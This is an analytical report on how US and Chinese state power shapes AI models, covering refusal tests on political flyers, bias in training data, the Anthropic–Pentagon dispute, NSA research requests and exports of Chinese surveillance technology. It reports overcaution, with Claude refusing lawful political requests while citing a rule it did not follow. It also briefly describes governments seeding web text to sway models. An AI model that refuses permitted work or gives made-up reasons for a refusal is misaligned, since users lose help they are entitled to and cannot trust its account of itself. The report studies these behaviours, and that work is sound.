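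Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi, and all five against the Saudi crown prince and the Thai king. It wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Some of its refusals cited a rule against such material about any political leader, which it did not follow. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which makes insulting the king a crime. The Board warns that a model's account of its own reasons is unreliable, so neither explanation establishes why either model refused.

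The Board could not determine the cause, but suggests some mixture of bias in the training text, side effects of post-training and companies' worries about legal risk. When it asked the models whether there were good reasons to join a protest, many advised against protesting in restrictive countries. The model's reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of those answers, compared with 12% for permissive places. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes advised against protesting in all five restrictive countries, but whenever it gave an opinion on supporting those governments, it advised against that too. Its advice against protesting therefore seems to reflect caution on the user's behalf more than sympathy for the governments.

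On the Board's opinion questions about China, all 60 of DeepSeek-V3's answers sided with the Chinese government, as did 84% of DeepSeek-R1's 56 answers. The share was 3% of 31 answers for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2% of 60 for Grok. A Chinese and an American model can both refuse to write a flyer against Xi and still give nearly opposite answers about whether he deserves criticism.

Caution is an understandable reason to refuse, since someone who hands out a flyer against the king in Bangkok could go to prison. But a model could write the flyer and add a warning, and a Thai activist probably knows the danger better than the model does. A demonstrator in Brisbane usually faces much less danger, so the refusal mostly protects the ruler.

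Caution about local law also can't explain the refusals about Taiwan, which protects political speech well. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The refusals may be due to how contentious the subject is, and Taiwan is contentious largely because Beijing claims it.

The Board tested only two kinds of critical request, in one language, through programming interfaces rather than the apps that most people use. Companies have replaced some of these models since March and have offered little explanation. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Meta declined to comment on the findings, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

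### How models rate world leaders

If models inherited their country's politics in general, Chinese models should rate autocrats more favorably than American models do. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, tested this on the leaders of 197 countries. They adapted 39 questions from opinion polls, asked eight models each question about each leader, and converted the answers to a scale from −1 (unfavorable) to +1 (favorable). The table shows how much higher each model rated democratic leaders than authoritarian ones.

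| Model | Made in | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | US | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Every model rated democratic leaders above authoritarian ones in both languages. In English, the gap was wider for the two Chinese models than for four of the five American ones. Switching to Mandarin raised every model's rating of authoritarian leaders and usually narrowed the gap, much as Waight and colleagues found. The figures for Grok and Claude are less reliable because both models often refused to answer.

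Models do not consistently favor their own country's leaders. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had four models rate six leaders in March 2025. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, but it consistently rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi. The French model, Mistral, rated Macron no higher than the others did. All four models, two of them American, rated Trump negatively.

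Other tests give conflicting results on whether a model takes its country's side in world affairs. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), researchers showed models the same policies and changed only which power endorsed them. GPT-5 scored policies 80.5 on average when the United States endorsed them and 66.6 when China did. Claude and Gemini also gave lower scores to policies endorsed by China or Russia, while DeepSeek was the exception. This supports the premise, since the American models favored their own side. But *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) placed models on a scale based on United Nations votes, and DeepSeek was closer to the American position than GPT-5, Gemini or Claude were.

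Broader tests of values mostly go against the premise. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries, using two questionnaires on morals and values. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese made only a slight difference. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes, in English only, and found that models from authoritarian countries did not express more of these attitudes than the others. The three highest scorers came from the United States, the European Union and Russia.

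Some national differences appear inside the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for finding internal patterns that one model has and another lacks. Meta's Llama had a pattern tied to text about American superiority, and Alibaba's Qwen had one tied to Chinese government control. Such a pattern shows that a model represents a subject distinctly, not that it agrees with a government about it.

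These results fit together if national politics affects models only on a narrow range of subjects. Developers everywhere train on much of the same English-language text, which would give their models similar general values. Chinese companies then train their models to take official positions on a few subjects that matter to the party. A Chinese model can therefore prefer democratic leaders in general and still defend Xi. For the freedom versus control framing, this means a Chinese model is unlikely to spread a general preference for autocracy, but quite likely to spread Beijing's account of China.

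### Why the cause of a limit matters

A refusal may come from a government order, the training text, a developer's caution or a company's policy on politics. More than one of these can affect the same model.

| Cause | How it limits answers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| State command | The regulator sets tests for forbidden answers and can shut down a service that fails | The Chinese government |
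| Training text | State media fills the web, censors remove criticism, and the model learns from what is left | Developers, in part |
| Caution | A developer trains its model to avoid harm, and the model refuses lawful requests that look risky | The developer |
| Company policy | A developer decides that its model should not take sides | The developer |

The clearest difference between the two countries is that Chinese law pushes companies toward refusals like those Pan and Xu counted, while no American law requires a model to refuse a flyer against Xi. Company policy explains some American refusals, since Anthropic says it trains Claude to be even-handed on politics. But an even-handed policy should treat Xi and Trump alike, so it cannot explain why Claude wrote flyers against only one of them.

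Whatever the cause of the refusal, a user in Brisbane doesn't get the flyer from Claude, but the cause affects what they can do next. They can switch to Grok and have it within a minute, whereas every approved chatbot available to a user in Chengdu follows the same rules.

Whether the company or the state sets a model's limits matters even more when those limits need correcting. An American company can retrain an overcautious model without anyone's permission, and Google already had a model that refused none of the Board's requests for flyers and limericks. DeepSeek would put its service at risk if it offered the public in China an uncensored version like Perplexity's.

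Bias from training text is harder to correct, even for a company that wants to. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular texts without damaging the model. A company could close the gap between languages by translating every Chinese question into English, but Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide the bias without removing it. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School who worked on neither study, told the Associated Press that developers could avoid counting thousands of copies of one state story as independent sources. He also suggested testing models in many languages.

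Removing copies reduces the excess of official text, but it cannot restore articles that censors deleted or that journalists were afraid to write. The imbalance is worse because state outlets often publish for free, while independent newspapers increasingly put their work behind paywalls. *The New York Times* has also sued to keep its articles out of training data. Developers that want a better balance may have to pay for independent journalism.

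Governments now also have a reason to flood the web with text meant to influence AI models. The *Nature* paper predicts that they will try, if they haven't already. A company could correct its model by finding and removing such text against a government's wishes, but a Chinese company could hardly do that with text from its own government.

Nothing guarantees that American companies will use their freedom to make corrections. The Oversight Board wants them to publish how they respond to government requests that affect their models, and to tell users when a law, a company policy or official pressure has shaped a refusal. Users would then get reasons they could check instead of invented rules like the one Claude cited. The disclosures would also cover requests from the US government, whose influence on American models none of these tests measured.

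## State power over AI in the United States

American companies can retrain their models without government permission, but the government can still pressure them. It buys AI systems, it can punish a supplier, and its intelligence agencies can make requests that are hard to refuse. Whether the "freedom versus control" framing is accurate depends on what limits this power.

### What "freedom" has to mean

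The "freedom" in the framing more exactly means that the law limits what the state may order, and that people and companies have practical means of refusing an order that goes too far. It can't mean an absence of state power, because the American state does intervene in AI. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from censoring or punishing most speech. Courts can cancel an official's order, newspapers can expose it, voters can replace the official, and companies can decline to sell.

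Article 35 of China's constitution also guarantees freedom of speech and of the press. But Chinese courts cannot strike down laws that violate the constitution, and the Communist Party lets no rival compete with it for office. The two countries therefore differ less in whether they promise free speech than in whether anyone can hold the government to that promise, and how difficult and risky it is to do so.

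American courts have not settled whether an AI model's answers count as protected speech. If they do, a US version of China's ban on harming "the nation's image" would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Otherwise, Congress would have more power to decide what chatbots may say.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over state laws on how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court majority treated a company's choices about which posts to show as the company's own expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether that would still hold if a company left those choices to an AI system. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia had sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Conway declined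 to hold, at that early stage, that the words were speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information.

The users' right to receive information may matter more. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. By the same logic, Washington would struggle to ban a Chinese chatbot for repeating Beijing's views on Taiwan. It has more room to act if it can give another reason. In January 2025 the Court unanimously upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American users, relying mainly on the government's concern about the data the app collects.

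### The order against "woke AI"

Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025, the day the White House released its AI Action Plan. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires factual accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

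The second principle is less neutral than its name suggests. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the suspect concepts. It includes no example from the political right. An official could decide that an accurate summary of research on hiring discrimination breaks the rule, much as a Chinese official could decide that an accurate answer about a famine harms the nation's image.

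However, the order binds agencies and reaches companies only through their contracts with those agencies. It also warns against regulating how models work in the private market and allows exceptions for national security systems. If a vendor breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. Agencies had to put the principles into their contracts, collect documents such as the model's usage policy, and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The rules do not specify test questions or a passing score. A company can meet much of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the instructions it gives its model.

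Two Supreme Court cases suggest how far this buying power can go. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court let the government consider "decency" when awarding arts grants because the government can choose what it funds. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), it stopped the government from requiring health charities to adopt an official position on prostitution as a condition of funding, because the requirement controlled what they said outside the funded program. An agency can therefore probably require a "neutral" chatbot for its own staff, but it would have a weak legal case for requiring the company's public chatbot to meet the same standard.

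In practice the two may be hard to separate, because a company that doesn't want to maintain two models may change the one it sells to everyone, without an order that a court could review. American officials have also tried to influence public chatbots more directly. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

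In China, a developer that breaks the political rules can have its public service shut down. In February 2023, a few days after the launch of ChatYuan, an early Chinese chatbot, users posted screenshots in which it called Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war of aggression. The service went offline, with a notice citing violations of the law. In the United States, a model that failed the "woke AI" test would remain available to everyone except federal agencies.

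### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, concerned what the government may do with a model it has bought, whereas the purchasing order concerns what a model may write. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

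Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their contracts allowed them to use it for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or shut off a model after delivering it.

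In fall 2025 the department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, and that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. The department held that the military decides how to fight, and that no supplier should have a veto.

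On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin noted that the threats conflicted, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

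Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the risk designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

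Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had invoked two laws. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that this is partly why the courts' early rulings differed.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
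| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Lin relied largely on the government's own words for her finding on speech. Michael's memorandum justifying the label cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had condemned the company's "arrogance". Lin also found that the department had dropped its early claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. She struck down the wider bans too, but rejected Anthropic's separate argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

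The two judges in the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic cannot alter a model that the military already has, but it shapes each new version through training, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

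The military's worry is reasonable because a buyer cannot test a model for every situation in which it might refuse to work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to that uncertainty. But every AI developer shapes its models through training, so the majority's reasoning could cover any of them. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, similarly complains about the uncertainty for contractors.

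On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

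The military did not wait for the outcome. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described its fast move to other companies' models. Other agencies kept working with Anthropic. News outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was deploying the company's Mythos model.

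There is no public record of a Chinese AI company refusing terms set by the army, so any comparison relies on companies and executives that displeased the state in other ways. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support intelligence work. After the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in 2021, regulators had its apps removed from Chinese app stores within days, and in 2022 they fined it about $1.2 billion. Didi said it sincerely accepted the decision. Ren Zhiqiang, a property executive, published an essay in 2020 criticizing Xi Jinping's handling of the pandemic, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, officially for corruption.

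Trump and Hegseth also set out to make a public example of a company, using methods that had something in common with Beijing's. But Anthropic was able to sue within days, and it won an order suspending the measures 17 days after filing. Amodei remained free and continued to criticize the government.

### A request to stop research

A government request can be harder to challenge than an order, because there may be nothing to take to court. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) publicly described new attacks on two encryption methods, but the attacks did not put systems in use at risk. Later findings by Anthropic and OpenAI stayed private.

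The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs had paused.

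OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 5 December with a joint statement that announced no pause. The companies said they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

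The government has no general power to order private researchers to stop doing mathematics. It can classify research that it pays for, control some exports of technical knowledge, and put secrecy orders on patent applications. In 1978 it put a secrecy order on a patent application for an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests. In the 1990s, publishing encryption software online could require an export license, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over the restriction. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his code was protected speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

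Keeping a dangerous discovery quiet while others fix the problem is ordinary practice in computer security, and a company that agrees to do so has not lost its freedom. VandeHei calls the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking". It is less clear whether the companies could comfortably have refused. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech, but a company that wants government contracts may go along without any explicit threat. Anthropic had already seen that refusing the government could have consequences.

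VandeHei's other claim is more troubling for the American side of the "freedom versus control" framing. He reports that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. This is one report without named sources, but if it is accurate, the government is controlling the release of AI models with no published rules or reasons, and courts cannot easily review decisions that both the government and the developers keep secret.

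China has made similar cooperation compulsory. Since September 2021, companies have had to report software flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, and researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix exists. That November, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used on servers worldwide, and reported it to the program's American maintainers. In December the ministry suspended the division from a security partnership for six months for not telling it promptly. An American company can at least reply publicly to a request to pause without announcing a pause.

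### Surveillance and the meaning of "lawful"

Anthropic's objection to "all lawful uses" depends on how much surveillance the law allows. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant before the government searches someone's private property or messages. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended this to the location history that phone companies hold. But agencies can often buy similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of its agencies had broken their own privacy rules when using purchased location data. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop such purchases, but it stalled in the Senate.

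AI makes this gap more important. Suppose an agency buys records on 10 million people, and an analyst needs ten minutes to review each person. Reviewing everyone would take more than 800 analysts a full year, so no agency would do it. A language model could do it in days, and each step might be lawful because the agency bought the records.

US agencies already use AI to watch people. The technology news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that immigration agents were using an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by pointing a phone at their faces. Axios reported the same year that the State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, in order to cancel their visas. In September 2025 a federal judge, William Young, ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens over pro-Palestinian views.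 His ruling concerned the deportations and did not restrict the search technology.

Courts have trouble checking secret surveillance. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the interception of foreigners' communications because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had intercepted theirs. A few months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed the bulk collection of telephone records. An appeals court ruled that program unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it that year. Both acted only after Snowden broke the law to reveal the program, and he has lived in Russia ever since to avoid prosecution.

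Chinese law protects people against surveillance by companies, sometimes effectively. In 2021 a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete the facial data of Guo Bing, a law professor who had sued it over compulsory face scans. The law offers much less protection against the state. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang and found that it directed officers to investigate people for lawful behavior, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding their neighbors. No Uyghur is known to have defeated that system in court. Lawyers who challenge the state also face danger. Wang Quanzhang, who defended political activists, was one of about 300 lawyers and activists whom police rounded up from July 2015, and was later sentenced to four and a half years in prison for subversion.

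### Are the checks working?

The Anthropic case is the best evidence that the US government's power over AI companies has limits. Anthropic refused to accept a contract term from the US military, and a judge protected it from the harshest retaliation. Its supporters in court included the libertarian Cato Institute, 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. In the cryptography episode, reporters published the government's request within weeks. Any of these events would be extraordinary in China.

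The same record also supports a more pessimistic reading, that a company planning its next contract can hardly count on drawing a sympathetic judge. Of the four judges who ruled on the two designations, two sided with Anthropic and two with the government, so one different vote in Washington would have reversed the appeals ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes that Katsas and Rao, who formed the majority in that ruling, are both Trump appointees. Joe Biden appointed Lin. Party does not explain every vote, since a Republican president also appointed Henderson.

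The checks also depend on which firm is involved. Anthropic was rich enough to absorb the loss and fight two lawsuits at once, but a small contractor would probably have signed. Anthropic's refusal also did not stop the government from getting what it wanted. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The right to decline lets a company avoid taking part in surveillance, but it protects citizens only if every capable supplier declines or the law forbids the surveillance.

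Both readings can be true because they describe different parts of the system. American checks on state power are strong when the government acts publicly against a target that can afford lawyers. They are much weaker when it acts in secret, buys data instead of seizing it, or makes requests privately.

### The power of the companies

Critics of the framing also object that private companies control speech. The First Amendment restricts the government, so someone whose chatbot refuses to write a protest flyer has no constitutional claim against its developer. A handful of companies decide what chatbots will write for more than a billion users. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed because the answers were absurd,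 and a subtler change might have lasted longer.

The Anthropic dispute raises the same objection in another form, since Amodei, unlike the president, was not elected. In its paper on the race with China, quoted in Backer's *Science Fiction Double Feature* (2026), Anthropic argues that responsibility for AI's rules "should rest with democratically elected governments". But three months earlier, the company had refused to let an elected government use its model for every lawful purpose.

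These positions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic claimed a right to refuse a sale, not a right to stop the military from building autonomous weapons, and it offered to help the military move to another supplier. An elected government that wants a tool can buy it elsewhere or ask Congress for the power to compel a sale. But as fewer companies can build the best models, refusal becomes more like a veto, and a seller's terms can then decide a public question that legislators have avoided.

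Private control differs from state control mainly because users can switch to another company's model. Switching protects users only while companies make different choices. A government could make those choices more alike if it is every company's largest customer or can threaten them all with the same label.

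## Whether exported AI carries a political system with it

Under the freedom versus control framing, the choice foreign governments and users make between American and Chinese suppliers has political consequences. Surveillance systems provide the longest record for checking this, because Chinese companies have sold cameras, facial recognition and police command centers abroad for well over a decade. Their language models gained many foreign users only in 2025.

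### How Chinese police contracts led to exports

A facial recognition program improves when its developer trains it on more faces, filmed from more angles. Chinese police have far more of this footage than any company could collect, and suppliers often gain access to it when they win a police contract.

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) estimated how much access to police camera footage helps Chinese companies develop commercial software. It compared companies that won police contracts in areas with many high-resolution street cameras with companies that won them in areas with few. Over three years, a contract in a camera-rich area led a company to release about two more commercial programs than a contract elsewhere did. All these companies had the money and connections that come with police work, and the two groups had released software at a similar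 pace beforehand, so the footage is the most likely reason for the difference.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that police bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. To test whether the software worked, the researchers used the weather, which affects how many people protest. Weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police already had more of the software. These police forces also later hired fewer staff and shifted toward skilled desk jobs, which gives limited support to Amodei's fear that machines will replace human enforcers.

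The suppliers also gained. Two years after its first contract with police in an area with unrest, a company had released about ten more programs, or 49% more, than it otherwise would have. Such a contract tripled the likelihood that a company would start exporting.

China's demand for political control helped create a competitive AI export industry. But foreign customers don't necessarily want the software for political control, since a city can also use it to find stolen cars.

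### Who buys, and when

The best-known early count, Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2019), found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied the technology to 63 countries, with Huawei alone supplying at least 50, and American companies supplied it to 32. About half of the advanced democracies used such systems, a higher share than among closed autocracies.

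These figures are now out of date, and they were probably too low even then. IPVM, which covers the video surveillance industry, objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that AI cameras were far more widely available than the index suggested. Greitens (2020) thought policymakers had underestimated the spread of Chinese systems. Freedom House discussed 18 countries in 2018, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute covered 43 in 2019. Part of the apparent growth from 18 to 43 to 63 must come from more thorough searching.

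The most careful measurement so far is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025). They started with Feldstein's sources, searched news reports and company websites for further sales, and added companies from a financial database. Software picked out possible deals and people checked them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China had 250 deals and the United States 215.

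Most of their analysis covers the 100 largest economies. It separates mature democracies from autocracies and weak democracies, using a standard political science score. The average country in each group made this many deals:

| Supplier | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Democracies buy more than twice as much surveillance AI as other countries, mainly because they are richer. But when the researchers allowed for income and compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and drones, they found that China was 22 percentage points more likely than expected to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies. For American exports, the difference was close to zero. Recipients of Chinese aid were no more likely to buy than other countries, so the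 sales do not seem to be a by-product of aid.

Autocracies and weak democracies were also seven to ten percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from a Chinese supplier in years when unrest was well above the country's usual level. The researchers found no such rise in the years just before or after, in mature democracies, or in purchases from American companies. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern. The estimate for surveillance AI is barely distinguishable from chance, though it changes little when the researchers account for trade and economic growth.

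The data also come mostly from public announcements, and an American company might keep quiet about a sale to a dictator. To check, the researchers left out the United States and compared China with everyone else, which gave similar results. They could find a price for only about 5% of the deals, so a sale of a few cameras can count the same as a sale of a national network.

### What happens to the buyer's institutions

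If surveillance systems carry a political system with them, buyers' institutions should change after the purchase. Beraja and colleagues found that elections became less fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They found no consistent decline in election fairness among mature democracies that did the same.

However, a government that feels threatened may buy cameras, harass the opposition and silence the press at the same time. The researchers suggest that the purchases and the decline both result from a move toward political control, and they do not claim that one caused the other. They also found a decline of similar size among autocracies and weak democracies that bought American surveillance AI during unrest, although that estimate is less certain. If the systems carried their makers' politics, American ones should not be associated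 with worse elections.

Another of their comparisons is weak evidence because it rests on only six cases. Of the 21 countries that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If those six democracies had fallen among the 44 countries at random, a gap at least this large in the same direction would have appeared about 11% of the time.

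Records of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017 give stronger evidence that the equipment itself matters. The projects included telecommunications networks as well as cameras. After a project, autocracies filtered the internet, shut it down and monitored social media more than comparable countries without one. Democracies showed no clear change. The measures of repression are based on experts' ratings, and some projects are missing from the records because Huawei is secretive about its contracts.

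Gagliardone (2020) studied African countries and concluded that greater Chinese financing had not led to more authoritarianism or to the adoption of a Chinese model of the internet. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, likewise argues that scholars have overstated China's export of digital repression. These findings conflict less with the Huawei record than they seem to, because an existing autocracy can monitor many more of its citizens, and leave them worse off, without changing its form of government.

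### Why police and mayors buy

Huawei sells packages, under names such as "Safe City", that connect street cameras, and often facial recognition and number plate readers, to a police command center. Officials have ordinary reasons to want one, such as fighting crime and terrorism, managing traffic and looking modern. Chinese suppliers are also cheap. Huawei's telecommunications equipment can cost 30% less than its competitors', and Chinese state banks lend governments the money to buy it.

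In the CIVICUS interview *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, Wairagala Wakabi, who runs an African digital rights group, summarizes research on 11 African countries whose governments have spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built systems. Nigeria has spent the most, over $470 million, followed by Mauritius with $456 million and Kenya with $219 million. Wakabi found no convincing evidence that the systems had reduced crime in any of the 11 countries.

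The Chinese surveillance system in Mauritius cost roughly $360 per person in a population of about 1.3 million, compared with about $2 per person in Nigeria. Mauritius has long been among Africa's strongest democracies, so a large order for Chinese surveillance does not show that the customer wants a Chinese form of government. But a supplier can export secretive practices even to a democracy. The Mauritian contract limited public scrutiny by requiring the police to invoke confidentiality when citizens' groups asked questions.

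Training can spread practices too. *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* (2024), from the International Republican Institute, an American organization that promotes democracy, describes surveillance training given by Huawei, the camera maker Hikvision and the forensics company Meiya Pico. An officer who learns how Chinese police sort and search footage may pick up their ideas about whom to watch, though nobody has measured how often that happens.

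### Kampala, from purchase to use

In 2015 Ugandan President Yoweri Museveni accepted a small surveillance system from China, with 20 cameras at 10 points in the capital, Kampala. After gunmen killed the police force's spokesman in March 2017, he ordered cameras for the whole city. Police signed a $126 million contract with Huawei, according to Reuters' *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*, and argued that the cameras would cut violent crime.

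By August 2019, work on the surveillance system in and around Kampala was about 85% complete, and a police spokesman said the cameras were "already transforming modern-day policing", according to The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*. Opposition politicians expected to be its targets, and one of them, Ingrid Turinawe, called it "a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us" in BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019).

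The same month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officials in 2018 to read the messages of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become Museveni's most popular opponent. Police used what they learned to stop his planned rallies and arrest him. Huawei rejected the allegations. The newspaper found no evidence that executives in China had known about or approved the help, or that any special feature of Huawei's equipment had made the spying possible.

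In November 2020, Wine's arrest during an election campaign set off protests, and security forces killed more than 50 people. Police had arrested more than 800 people by the time they confirmed using the Huawei cameras, with facial recognition and number plate readers, to track down suspects. The cameras allowed them to find protesters who had already gone home. Wakabi writes that, more generally, Ugandan authorities identify people and keep monitoring them after a protest has ended.

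The Observer (Uganda) reports that the system in Kampala now has 1,800 cameras with facial recognition linked to a national police command center, and that officials justify the monitoring with vague laws on security and terrorism. Uganda's constitution protects privacy, but the courts have not stopped the police.

Museveni has ruled Uganda since 1986, and his police were beating and arresting opponents long before they had facial recognition. Huawei's equipment, and perhaps its staff, made them better able to do what they already wanted to do. The government has also not stuck to Chinese suppliers. When it decided in 2021 to put tracking devices in every vehicle, it hired a Russian company.

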